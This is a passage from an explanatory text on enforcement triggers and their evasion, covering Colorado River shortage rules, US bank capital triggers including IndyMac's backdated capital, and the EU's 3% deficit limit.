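Even the unadjusted cuts were far smaller than the Bureau thought necessary. In June 2022 its commissioner, Camille Calimlim Touton, told a Senate committee that water users needed to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet in 2023 to protect the reservoirs. She gave the states about 60 days to agree on a plan and said the Bureau would act alone if it had to.

No cut in the schedule was that large. The last step, which applied when the lake fell below 1,025 feet, took 1.1 million acre-feet from the three states and 275,000 from Mexico. The states had written the schedule for a milder drought, so even an honest reading of the trigger would have left the Bureau at least several hundred thousand acre-feet short of its lowest target.

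By 16 August, the day the Bureau announced the adjusted reading, the states had run out of time without producing a plan that met the target, according to the Water for Arizona Coalition's *Bureau of Reclamation Confirms Deeper Colorado River Shortages in 2023* (2022). The Interior Department did not impose one. It said it would prepare to release less than 7 million acre-feet a year from Glen Canyon Dam if necessary, work out rules for Lake Mead below 1,025 feet, study changes to both dams and invest in voluntary conservation. The only mandatory cuts for 2023 were those already in the schedule.

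Touton had made this delay easy by naming an amount and a deadline without dividing the amount among the states or specifying what the Bureau would do to each of them if they failed. A state therefore faced no definite loss if it offered nothing, and might end up giving more than its neighbours if it offered first.

The department said it was still seeking consensus. It probably also wanted to avoid a lawsuit. When it issued rules on 21 August 2026 without the agreement of all seven states, Nevada sued it within three days.

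### Paying users to leave water in the lake

Congress had just given the department an alternative to forcing cuts. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 provided $4 billion for water management and conservation in the Colorado basin and other places with similar drought. That autumn the Bureau offered Lower Basin users $330 for each acre-foot they left in Lake Mead under a one-year agreement, rising to $400 under a three-year agreement.

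In May 2023 Arizona, California and Nevada offered to save at least 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, with federal money paying for 2.3 million of it. The Interior Department made the 3 million part of its operating rules in 2024, according to a government announcement reposted by Certrec, a compliance company. That averages 750,000 acre-feet a year over the four years from 2023, while Touton had asked for at least 2 million in 2023 alone.

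A snowy winter helped make the smaller amount acceptable by partly refilling the reservoirs. In August 2023 the Bureau eased the shortage for 2024 back to the 2022 level, according to the Water News Network's *Reclamation Announces 2024 Operating Conditions for Lake Powell and Lake Mead*. Nobody knew in August 2022 that the snow was coming, though a large forced cut then might have looked excessive a year later. The relief the snow gave the states was lost over the next three years.

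A payment for stopping can change the decision in the same way as a penalty for carrying on. In the earlier worked example, either would do so if it were above 4. A farmer who has agreed to a price also has little reason to sue, unlike the landowners at Byron Shire, who faced most of the cost of retreat themselves.

Paying for water cuts leads irrigation districts to expect payment in a crisis, which gives them less reason to save water beforehand and more reason to refuse the first offer. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example illustrates the same problem. One remedy would be to set the price when writing the trigger, as the 2007 guidelines set the cuts, so that nobody gains by holding out. The Colorado River states and the federal government instead negotiated the price after the lakes were already low. The money was also temporary, despite the river's lasting water shortage.

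### The end of the 2007 rules

The years 2024, 2025 and 2026 were all dry, and the last of those winters brought the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s. In the spring of 2026 the Interior Department cut the release from Glen Canyon Dam to 6 million acre-feet, holding back about 1.5 million, three times as much as in 2022. By August Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, less than at any time since Powell began to fill in 1963.

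The 2007 guidelines and the 2019 plan were due to expire at the end of that year. The department had formally started work on replacing them in June 2023 (Bureau of Reclamation, *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*), but the states could not agree on who should take the cuts. The Lower Basin wanted mandatory cuts in all seven states. The Upper Basin argued that its users already get less water when snowfall is poor, and that operations should follow the river's actual supply (The Fence Post, *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years*). The Secretary brought the seven governors together several times, but they did not reach an agreement.

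In 2007 the states agreed on a schedule before anyone knew when the first cut would come. By 2026 each state could estimate how much water it would lose the following year under a given formula. This is another example of time inconsistency, because the schedule had a set expiry date, which came when the states were least able to agree on a replacement.

### The rules for 2027 and 2028

On 21 August 2026 the Interior Department adopted a ten-year framework and, within it, detailed rules for two years. Its *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) sets a flat cut for the Lower Basin of 1.25 million acre-feet in each year. The three Lower Basin states had proposed that amount in May (Lower Division States, 2026). If the states complete their sharing agreement, the cuts will compare with the old schedule as follows.

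| | Largest cut in the old schedule | Cut in 2027 and in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 720,000 acre-feet | 760,000 |
| California | 350,000 | 440,000 |
| Nevada | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 1,100,000 | 1,250,000 |

Every state gives up more water than it would have under the largest cuts in the old schedule. The cut also no longer depends on the exact level of Lake Mead, so an adjustment like the one in 2022 could not reduce it.

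However, the rules set no further cuts if the lake keeps falling. If any monthly forecast shows Lake Mead dropping below 1,010 feet within the next 12 months, the Secretary must consult the states and tribes "to consider potential actions". This rule specifies the indicator, the threshold and who checks it, but the only action it requires is consultation. The ten-year framework allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year, but it also leaves the amount to be decided after consultation.

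Lake Powell has a more detailed trigger. Each August the Bureau forecasts the lake's level on 1 October, when the water year begins, and uses that forecast to choose which release to test first.

| Lake Powell's projected level on 1 October | How the Bureau sets the year's initial release |
|---|---|
| 3,565 feet or higher | It tries 8.23 million acre-feet, then 8 million, then 7.5 million |
| 3,540 to 3,565 feet | It tries 8 million, then 7.5 million, then 7 million |
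| Below 3,540 feet | It tries 7 million, and if that is too much, waits until April to decide |

In the upper two ranges, the Bureau chooses the first release amount that its model shows will keep the lake at or above 3,510 feet. From October to April it checks the forecast every month and can reduce the year's release to 6 million acre-feet. If the lake still seems likely to fall below 3,500 feet, the Secretary consults the states and tribes about further steps, and the framework allows a release as low as 5 million.

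The first reading came with the rules. Lake Powell was heading for a level between 3,510 and 3,540 feet, so the Bureau announced an expected release of 6 to 7 million acre-feet and left the final figure until April 2027, as Western Water's *The Decision* (2026) reports. The delay is reasonable because by April the Bureau can measure most of the winter's snow. The rule allows the wait and sets its end, so the Bureau can't extend it indefinitely without breaking the rule. Until then, the Bureau limits monthly releases so that waiting doesn't use up water it may need to save.

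These readings rely on the Bureau's middle forecast, which has about an even chance of overestimating inflow. In August 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation (2022) also ran a more cautious, low-inflow case, which had Lake Powell at 3,484 feet by the end of 2023, too low to generate power. Using the low case would make the trigger fire earlier and cause more false alarms, the same trade-off New Zealand planners face when they choose how many floods to count. The new rules deal with this trade-off partly by leaving a 20-foot margin between 3,510 feet and the level at which the turbines stop.

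The Secretary can change all of this. The Secretary must consult the states before any substantive amendment but doesn't need their consent, and can depart from normal operations in "extraordinary circumstances". The department also expects to replace the rules every two years. Frequent revision should prevent another schedule from becoming too weak for the drought, as the 2007 one did. But it also means that when the states bargain over each new set of rules, they will know the latest lake levels and whether they face a large cut.

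Downstream users are already contesting the longer framework. According to The Nevada Independent, it imposes no mandatory cuts on the Upper Basin, and after 2028 it would divide Lower Basin cuts by seniority unless the states agree otherwise. Nevada could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet, or 71% (Heath (2026), *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*). Arizona asked to join Nevada's lawsuit on 16 October, arguing that the plan would devastate its economy (Myskow (2026), *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*). Mexico, by contrast, signed a new agreement with the United States on 2 September that gives it less water but more certainty (Hager (2026), *U.S. and Mexico sign new Colorado River sharing deal*).

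The Interior Department must start work on the next set of rules by 1 October 2027. Under its timetable, the seven states have until 1 May 2028 to submit a joint proposal for the years that follow.

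## Capital triggers for failing banks in the United States

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board changed its test for failing lenders six times between November 1980 and the end of 1982, whereas the Bureau of Reclamation adjusted its reading of Lake Mead once, in August 2022. The Board supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took savings deposits and lent the money to home buyers. It required each thrift to keep a minimum net worth, meaning assets minus debts, to absorb losses.

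### Lower standards for failing thrifts

Thrifts had lent for decades at fixed rates. When interest rates climbed around 1980, they had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. The industry's tangible net worth fell from 5.3% of assets in 1980 to 0.5% in 1982, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Bank Board responded by lowering the net worth requirement and letting thrifts count more things as net worth.

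| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | The minimum falls from 5% of insured deposits to 4% |
| September 1981 | Thrifts may spread losses on asset sales over ten years and carry the remainder as an "asset" |
| September 1981 | Thrifts may count certificates that their deposit insurer buys from them, usually with notes and not cash |
| January 1982 | The minimum falls to 3% |
| July 1982 | Thrifts may write off goodwill over as long as 40 years, instead of ten |
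| Late 1982 | Thrifts may count increases in the market value of their own premises |

The goodwill change was perhaps the most far-reaching. Suppose a healthy thrift takes over a failed one that has a $100,000 mortgage paying 8% and owes a depositor $100,000. At current interest rates the mortgage is worth only $80,000, so the buyer has taken on a $20,000 shortfall. The buyer recorded this shortfall as an asset called goodwill. Writing it off over 40 years reduced reported profits by $500 a year, but the buyer could also count the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. These two entries alone added $1,500 a year to reported profits for the first decade. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up 67% of the capital that thrifts reported under the Board's rules.

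The number of insolvent thrifts therefore depended on the accounting method. For December 1982, GAO's *Forbearance for Troubled Institutions 1982-1986* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, gives 222 under ordinary accounting rules. The FDIC history gives 415 because it excludes goodwill and other intangible assets. GAO also found that the Board let 445 thrifts operate below even the reduced 3% minimum between December 1982 and September 1986. This is forbearance, a supervisor's choice not to enforce a rule against a party that has breached it.

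The Board had reasons to wait. Its insurance fund held $6.3 billion at the end of 1982, and a national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts then would have cost about $25 billion. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. According to *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost*, the lenient accounts also protected the careers of top officials by keeping the insurance fund from having to record its own losses.

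Interest rates fell, and the industry reported a profit every year from 1983 to 1986, but by 1985, 705 thrifts were insolvent. Lower rates helped less than officials had hoped, partly because homeowners could refinance their mortgages. The owners of an insolvent thrift also had a strong incentive to make risky loans, since they would keep any gains and the insurer would cover most of the losses.

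A Congressional Budget Office staff memorandum of June 1991 estimated the cost of the government's delay in dealing with insolvent thrifts. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker, describes how the analysts looked at 1,130 thrifts that the government had closed or sold since 1980, or expected to deal with in 1991. These had been insolvent for an average of 38 months before the government acted, and the cost was $127 billion in 1990 dollars. The analysts estimated that acting as soon as each thrift became insolvent would have cost $61 billion, so forbearance cost $66 billion.

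Some thrifts recovered, and a fair estimate should include the savings from forbearance in those cases. About 345 thrifts that had been insolvent at some time in the 1980s were solvent in 1991, although the CBO expected 70% of them to fail eventually. Allowing for the survivors lowered the CBO's estimate by only $1.5 billion.

### Prompt corrective action

Supervision of commercial banks had a similar problem. GAO's *Prompt and Forceful Regulatory Actions Needed* (1991) examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected its problems. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO testified that year that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases (summarized in *Bank Supervision*). It proposed a "tripwire system" that would make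 forceful action compulsory.

Congress adopted a version of this in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, under the name prompt corrective action. It sorts banks and thrifts into five categories by the ratio of their capital, which is roughly their net worth, to their assets, measured in several ways. Two of the ratios use risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. For example, many home loans count for half their value. The levels below applied in the crisis of 2007 to 2010.

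| Category | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 (core) capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / total assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No restriction |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs FDIC permission to take brokered deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
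| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, such as replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Receivership, normally within 90 days |

A bank falls into a lower category if it fails any one ratio. For example, a bank with total capital of 9% and Tier 1 capital of 6% of risk-weighted assets is undercapitalised if its Tier 1 capital is only 3.5% of total assets. A bank enters the lowest category, critically undercapitalised, when its tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less, whatever its other ratios. In receivership, the FDIC takes over the bank, pays or transfers the insured deposits and sells what assets it can.

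Congress took some of the trigger's six parts out of the supervisors' hands and left others there.

| Part | Prompt corrective action | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Capital ratios | Congress chose capital; regulators define the ratios |
| Threshold value | The levels for each category | Regulators, above a 2% floor that Congress set for the lowest category |
| Who reads it | The bank reports its ratios each quarter and the supervisor checks them | The bank and its supervisor |
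| Action | A minimum response for each category below the top | Congress |
| Deadline | 90 days for a critically undercapitalised bank | Congress |
| Rule for amendment | A new law for the actions, a new regulation for most levels | Congress and regulators |

The 90-day rule lets a supervisor do something other than close the bank if the FDIC agrees and both agencies document why this would cost the insurance fund less in the long run. The FDIC has good reason to be sceptical, because its fund pays if the delay goes badly. Thrift supervisors in the 1980s faced no such check, since the Bank Board controlled both supervision and the thrifts' insurance fund.

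When a failure causes a material loss to the fund, Congress also requires the supervisor's inspector general to report within six months on why it happened and whether the supervisor used prompt corrective action properly. One such report covered IndyMac, a California thrift that failed in July 2008.

### IndyMac's backdated capital

IndyMac made $90 billion of mortgages in 2006, often without verifying the borrower's income or assets, and sold such loans to investors. In 2007 the investors stopped buying, and IndyMac had to keep $10.7 billion of loans it had meant to sell. With only 33 branches, it had few ordinary depositors, so it turned to brokered deposits, which is money that brokers collect from savers and place with banks. These grew from about $1.5 billion in August 2007 to $6.9 billion in March 2008, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of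 IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009). If its total capital ratio fell below 10%, IndyMac would need the FDIC's permission to take more brokered deposits.

That spring IndyMac's auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed corrections that would have put the ratio for 31 March below 10%. On 9 May IndyMac's chief executive discussed them by telephone with an Ernst & Young partner and a regional director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had replaced the Bank Board as the thrifts' supervisor. *IndyMac not alone in book-cooking* (Henn, 2008) names the director as Darrel Dochow. The chief executive asked whether IndyMac could record a May contribution from its parent company as if it had arrived by 31 March, and Dochow agreed.

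The parent company paid in $50 million that day. IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to count as well capitalised, to the previous quarter. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) found that Dochow had approved this without any supporting documents. Ernst & Young accepted the entry only because the OTS had. It would otherwise have refused to sign off on the quarterly accounts, which IndyMac had to file on 15 May.

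An OTS spokesman later said the cases came down to "a piece of paper in a file", according to International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*. He had a point, because a thrift could properly count money that arrived after the quarter ended if its parent had signed a binding promise before quarter-end to provide it. IndyMac's parent had about $18.3 million in cash on 31 March, so it could have kept such a promise, but it had not made one. The date of the promise matters because a parent that commits beforehand has to guess how much its thrift will need. In May, everyone on the call knew the capital reading and could choose an amount to fix it.

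The OTS identified five other thrifts that had backdated contributions. In one case, the OTS's senior deputy director ordered the backdating after a regional official warned that the thrift lacked the necessary documents. In another, the thrift backdated a contribution over examiners' objections, and the OTS let the figures stand. That thrift's finance chief had argued that losing its top capital category would cut off its access to brokered deposits, which could set off a liquidity crisis. The OTS made only one of the six thrifts restate its accounts. The Treasury Office of Inspector General judged all six entries improper and called the involvement of such senior officials "alarming".

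The OTS let the thrift replace its capital reading with a better one, which does not quite fit any of the four usual ways to evade a trigger. The OTS did not change the 10% threshold, postpone the restriction or argue that the original reading was misleading.

The $18 million kept the restriction on brokered deposits from taking effect for about seven weeks, but it did not cause IndyMac's failure, which cost the insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion. The OTS had wasted far more time before that. From 2002 to 2007 it gave IndyMac an overall rating of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In April 2008 the examiner in charge raised the possibility of a formal order but worried that the publicity would make it harder for IndyMac to raise capital. A superior replied that this concern should not affect the decision, but the OTS did not take its first enforcement action until June.

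The OTS could also have acted in May without the auditor's corrections. In its quarterly filing, IndyMac reported a capital ratio of 10.26% but disclosed that recent downgrades of its mortgage securities would have reduced it to 9.27%. The Treasury Office of Inspector General concluded that the OTS should have used the lower figure to move IndyMac down a category. The OTS did so only on 1 July, after a senator's public letter about IndyMac's problems had led depositors to begin withdrawals that eventually totalled $1.55 billion. When the OTS closed IndyMac on 11 July, the thrift was still officially "adequately capitalised", so the 90-day clock had never started.

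Outsiders learned of the backdating because Ernst & Young had kept a note of the telephone call. The Securities and Exchange Commission found the note while reviewing the auditor's papers after the failure, and it reached the Treasury's inspector general through the FDIC's inspector general. The OTS, which Congress abolished in 2010, did not routinely check for backdating.

### Did the triggers fire too late?

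In the same law, Congress asked its auditors to review how prompt corrective action had worked across the industry. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) covers January 2006 to September 2010, when 569 banks and thrifts became undercapitalised or worse.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
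| Dissolved, often by merger, with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and off both lists | 30 |

Another 25 banks failed without their reported capital ever falling into the undercapitalised range. All 270 failures in the table cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets overall and 29.1% for the 25 banks that bypassed the process. After allowing for differences in the banks' finances, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

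That comparison can't show whether the law reduced losses. Banks that became undercapitalised were already in serious trouble, and the 25 others were often larger and more reliant on unstable funding. GAO's figures also omit banks that raised capital early to stay out of the lower categories. FDIC officials told the auditors that banks often hold more capital than the law requires so that they don't fall into those categories. Under Kydland and Prescott's argument, a credible rule should produce this kind of early benefit.

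The evidence on timing is stronger. Nearly half the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters, and 40% of those that went through the process entered it in one of the two lowest capital categories. Supervisors had usually seen trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had appeared on a supervisor's watch list in their last two years, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days.

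Supervisors often did little in response to the warning because the law did not require them to act on a watch list. GAO reviewed 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009. Half of them either received their first enforcement action outside prompt corrective action 180 days or less before failing or never received one. The proportion fell to 22% for banks that failed after June 2009, so supervisors were acting sooner.

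Even so, supervisors valued the mandatory steps. They told GAO that the law helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to forbear, and that the 90 days gave potential buyers time to inspect a bank's books, which led to higher bids. Some officials and an industry group complained that large banks were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2011) found that regulators had applied the triggers appropriately, but that the triggers had limited effect because they relied on capital and the downturn was so fast.

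### A lagging indicator

Capital is a lagging indicator, meaning that it changes only after a bank's problems have developed. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans and $10 million of capital, and its other ratios are fine. Borrowers who owe $15 million stop paying, and the bank will eventually recover $8 million of that. If it records the $7 million loss at once, it has $3 million of capital against $93 million of loans, or about 3%, and is significantly undercapitalised. If its managers expect most of these borrowers to catch up and record a loss of only $1 million, the ratio is still about 9%. The trigger therefore depends on the managers' forecast of losses, and they have a strong reason to be optimistic.

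Supervisors and auditors can challenge that forecast, as Ernst & Young did at IndyMac. But they have to win an argument about how much a borrower will repay, and the bank knows more about the borrower than they do.

GAO tested measures that might give earlier warning, including bad loans, earnings, liquid assets and how heavily a bank lent to one sector. Bad loans at banks that later failed began to diverge from those at healthy banks in 2006, years before most of the failures. A one-standard-deviation increase in bad loans raised the chance of failure within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. Using data from early 2008, a model combining several of these measures estimated an average failure risk of about 20% for banks that later failed without becoming undercapitalised, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

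A trigger based on such a model would still put some healthy banks through costly intervention, the same trade-off as counting floods in New Zealand. GAO nevertheless recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. Of the 29 specialists it surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the system. Their favourite options were to adjust the capital levels for each bank's risks, raise all the levels, and add a second indicator.

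Regulators have since changed the levels in both directions. In 2015 they raised the Tier 1 ratio that a bank needs to count as well capitalised from 6% to 8% of risk-weighted assets and added a separate test for common equity. In November 2025 they relaxed a leverage test for the insured subsidiaries of the largest banks from 6% of total exposures to at most 4%, starting in 2026. They argued that the old level discouraged banks from holding safe assets such as government bonds. Unlike the cuts of the early 1980s, this change did not come during a wave of failures, so regulators were not changing a trigger to avoid acting on it. It does show that they can still lower some of the thresholds without a vote in Congress.

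Capital still triggers the mandatory steps. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) proposed an alternative trigger based on how well a bank could cover its nonperforming assets, which are mostly loans whose borrowers have fallen behind. A missed payment is harder to dispute than a forecast of losses, but a lender can design loans so that borrowers rarely miss payments. IndyMac offered mortgages on which the minimum monthly payment could be less than the interest due, with the difference added to the debt. In 2006, 75% of the borrowers with these mortgages were paying only the minimum, which kept them up to date even though many owed more each month.

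## The European Union's 3% deficit limit

Unlike US supervisors, who enforce capital triggers on private banks, European governments enforce their budget trigger on one another. Under the EU treaties, a country whose annual budget deficit exceeds 3% of GDP may face an excessive deficit procedure, a series of increasingly strict orders that can end in fines. The Stability and Growth Pact, which the governments agreed in 1997 at Germany's urging, added deadlines and set the fines. Countries that share a currency have good reason to want such a rule, because they may have to rescue a member that borrows too much.

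### Who measures, recommends and votes

| Step | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Report the deficit each April and October | The national statistical office, checked by Eurostat, the EU's own |
| Assess whether a deficit above 3% is "excessive" | The European Commission, the EU's executive |
| Declare it excessive and set a deadline for correcting it | The Council, made up of national ministers, on a Commission proposal |
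| Find that the government has not taken effective action | The Council, on a Commission recommendation |
| Order specific measures, and impose fines (euro countries only) | The Council, on a Commission recommendation |

A deficit above 3% only starts an assessment. The Commission can still conclude that the excess is small and temporary, or that other factors excuse it. Each later step needs a qualified majority, currently 55% of the countries voting, with 65% of their combined population. The country concerned can't vote on its own case, but other countries over the limit can.

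### France and Germany in 2003

France and Germany each had a deficit of about 4% of GDP in 2003, their second year above the limit. The Council had told both to correct their deficits by 2004. That autumn the Commission concluded that neither had done enough and proposed to give them until 2005 in exchange for binding cuts in 2004.

On 25 November the finance ministers did not reach a majority for this. Instead, they accepted promises of somewhat smaller cuts and put the procedure "in abeyance". Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland objected. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case, and Italy, which chaired the meeting, became subject to the procedure itself in 2005. The decision was a delay, since nobody disputed the deficit figures.

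The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision. The Court held that the Council could not replace the treaty procedure with its own, or rewrite its earlier demands without a new Commission recommendation. But it also held that the Council had no duty to adopt what the Commission proposed, so the ministers could have lawfully spared France and Germany by failing to agree.

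In 2005 the governments, including those that had broken the rule, loosened the Pact. They kept the 3% limit but redefined its exceptions more broadly and let the Council extend a deadline after an unexpected economic shock. Previously a country could generally plead a severe recession only if its output had fallen by 2% in a year. After the change, any yearly fall was enough, as was a long period of very slow growth.

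### Why many economists disliked the limit

The ministers had a better case than their methods suggest. Guy Abeille, a former French budget official, has said that he and a colleague came up with 3% in under an hour in 1981 because the president wanted a simple figure to restrain his ministers' spending. Romano Prodi, who had to enforce the Pact as Commission president, called it "stupid" in 2002 because it was so rigid.

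Arithmetic links the 3% deficit limit to the treaty's 60% debt limit. If a country runs a deficit of d% of GDP every year and its GDP grows at a rate g, including inflation, its debt settles at roughly d/g. With a 3% deficit and 5% growth, that is 3/0.05, or 60% of GDP. With 3% growth, the same deficit leads to debt of about 100% of GDP. The Italian economist Luigi Pasinetti argued on these lines in 1998 that no single deficit figure could be right for every country.

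The limit can also make recessions worse. Suppose a country has a deficit of 2% of GDP when its output falls by 3%. Tax revenue drops and more people claim unemployment benefits, so the deficit grows by about half the fall in output, to 3.5%. The government has to reduce the deficit by 0.5% of GDP to meet the limit. But if each euro of spending cuts lowers output by a euro, half the saving is lost to lower tax revenue and higher benefit payments. The government therefore has to cut spending by 1% of GDP to reduce the deficit by 0.5%, and output falls by another 1%.

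These are good reasons to choose a different indicator, preferably before any country breaches the limit. They are a weaker excuse for France, which entered the slowdown with a deficit of around 1.5% of GDP after several years of growth. A government that balances its budget in good years can let its deficit grow by three percentage points in a recession before it reaches the limit.

### Reversed voting and the zero fines

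The euro debt crisis, which began in Greece in 2009, persuaded governments that enforcement by a vote of ministers was too weak. From December 2011, a Commission recommendation to fine a euro country stood unless a qualified majority of ministers voted it down within ten days. If ministers representing 60% of the population supported a fine, it would fail under today's ordinary voting rule, which requires 65%, but stand under the reversed rule. It would stand even if ministers representing 60% opposed it.

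Reversed voting covered only the penalties. The treaty still requires an ordinary majority to find that a government has not taken effective action. In the Fiscal Compact, a separate treaty signed in 2012, euro countries promised to support the Commission at that stage too, unless a qualified majority opposed it. The Compact also required countries to adopt a national mechanism to correct budget deviations automatically. In *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules*, Larch, Jankovics and Busse found that countries with better-designed mechanisms complied better with the EU rules. That may be partly because governments that already wanted budget discipline designed stronger mechanisms.

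In July 2016, the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to reduce their deficits, which triggered the new penalties. Their 2015 deficits were about 5% and 4.4% of GDP. The standard fine was 0.2% of GDP, roughly €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal, but the Commission could recommend reducing or cancelling it. The Commission recommended cancelling both fines, and the Council agreed in August.

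Reversed voting protects a tough proposal from the ministers, but it can't make the Commission propose one. By then, the Commission was open about its political judgements. That May, when a reporter asked its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, why France had received so much leniency, he answered, "because it is France".

Still, a fine would have enlarged the deficits it was meant to punish, and about a fifth of Spain's workforce was unemployed. Portugal's deficit fell to about 2% of GDP in 2016 and Spain's to about 2.5% in 2018, so both left the procedure without paying anything. Economic growth accounted for much of the reduction. But the next government to miss a deadline knew that Spain and Portugal had missed theirs without being fined.

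*European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (The Brussels Times, November 2026) reported that the EU had never fined a country or suspended its funds under the procedure. It came closest in 2012, when the Council voted to suspend €495 million of Hungary's EU funding but lifted the suspension three months later, before it took effect.

### How often governments comply

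The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, a panel that advises the Commission, scores every country's compliance for each year since 1998. Its *Compliance Tracker* covers four rules, on the deficit, the debt, the growth of public spending and the structural balance (the budget balance with the effects of booms and recessions removed). For each rule, the secretariat records whether the country met the limit and by what margin it met or missed it. A country that meets the deficit and debt rules but misses the other two scores 50% for the year.

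The researchers explained on VoxEU that they ignore the discretion the law allows, so a 9% deficit in the 2020 pandemic counts as a breach even though it was legal. The score therefore measures how often public finances stayed within the numerical limits, and a low score does not prove that a government evaded the rules.

Larch, Malzubris and Santacroce (2023) found that governments had complied in just over half of cases, with large and persistent differences between countries. Compliance also rose and fell with the economy, and they warn that this gives false signals of safety in good times. A boom brings in extra tax, so a government can stay under 3% while committing to spending it can't afford later.

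The limit does seem to affect how much governments borrow. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, economists at the International Monetary Fund, compared actual deficits with an estimate of what they would have been without the limit. They found fewer large deficits, but also fewer surpluses, and more deficits close to 3%. The Pact was meant to produce some of this clustering. The loss of surpluses is a drawback, because governments that let their deficits rise to the limit in good years can't borrow more in bad years without breaching it.

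Some governments got under the limit by misreporting. Greece joined the euro after declaring a deficit of 1.8% of GDP for 1999, which an audit in 2004 revised to 3.4%. In 2009 it first forecast a deficit of 3.7% for the year, but the final figure was about 15%. The EU then gave Eurostat power to audit national accounts and created fines for misreporting. Spain paid €19 million in 2015 because the Valencia region had hidden health spending, and Austria paid €27 million in 2018 over the accounts of the province of Salzburg.

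Outsiders can roughly check a country's reported deficit by comparing it with the rise in its debt. The two should be about equal each year, so a persistent gap suggests that some borrowing is missing from the deficit. The economists Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found in 2006 that euro countries had used such gaps to hide part of their deficits. According to Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 3.0% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026), Bulgaria's debt rose by €9.8 billion in 2025, about twice its deficit of €4.7 billion. The difference is worth asking about, though it may be innocent, since a government can borrow early and keep the cash.

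Deficit figures today can also go against a government that badly needs lower ones. Italy's deficit for 2025 was 3.1% of GDP, about €1.8 billion over the limit in an economy of €2.3 trillion. A result below 3% would have released Italy from its excessive deficit procedure before Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni sought re-election. Euractiv's *Italien bleibt in der Haushaltszwangsjacke der EU gefangen* reported that Italy's own statistical office confirmed that figure of 3.1% in September 2026.

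### Escape clauses since 2020

The 2011 reform added a general escape clause, which lets governments depart from the normal limits during a severe EU-wide downturn. They first used it in March 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. Cutting spending that year would have made no sense, and few people suggested it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine later gave governments a new reason to extend the clause, and it stayed in force through 2023.

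In 2024 the EU adopted reformed rules. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase* reported the Board's view that the Commission had relaxed its supervision during the changeover. The reform kept a clause that lets individual countries exceed their agreed spending, and in 2025 the Commission invited all of them to use it for defence. Until 2028, a country can exceed its agreed spending by up to 1.5% of GDP a year if the extra money goes to its armed forces. By June 2026, 17 countries had this allowance.

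That month the Commission widened the clause to cover spending that reduces dependence on imported fossil fuels, such as grants for cleaner heating. The Commission's *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience* (2026) limits this spending to 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total for 2026 to 2028, within the existing 1.5%. Estonia and Latvia had already used their full 1.5% on defence, but the Commission let them have the energy allowance too if they could show their finances were sustainable, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. The Commission accepted all 19 energy measures that Italy submitted (Spadaro, *Manovra, l'Italia incassa il via libera dell’UE e vede l’uscita dalla procedura*, 2026).

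Each of these decisions was a response to a real emergency, but together they mean that 2024 will be the only year from 2020 to 2028 without an escape clause in force.

### The rules in late 2026

Whether a country enters the procedure still depends on the 3% limit. Once a country is in the procedure, the Commission mainly checks whether its public spending is growing faster than the Council has allowed. This measure excludes interest payments and the extra unemployment benefits that a recession brings, and it takes account of tax changes. A government controls its spending much better than its deficit, so the new indicator addresses the economists' main complaint. Countries normally get four years to bring their finances into line, or seven if they promise reforms and investment.

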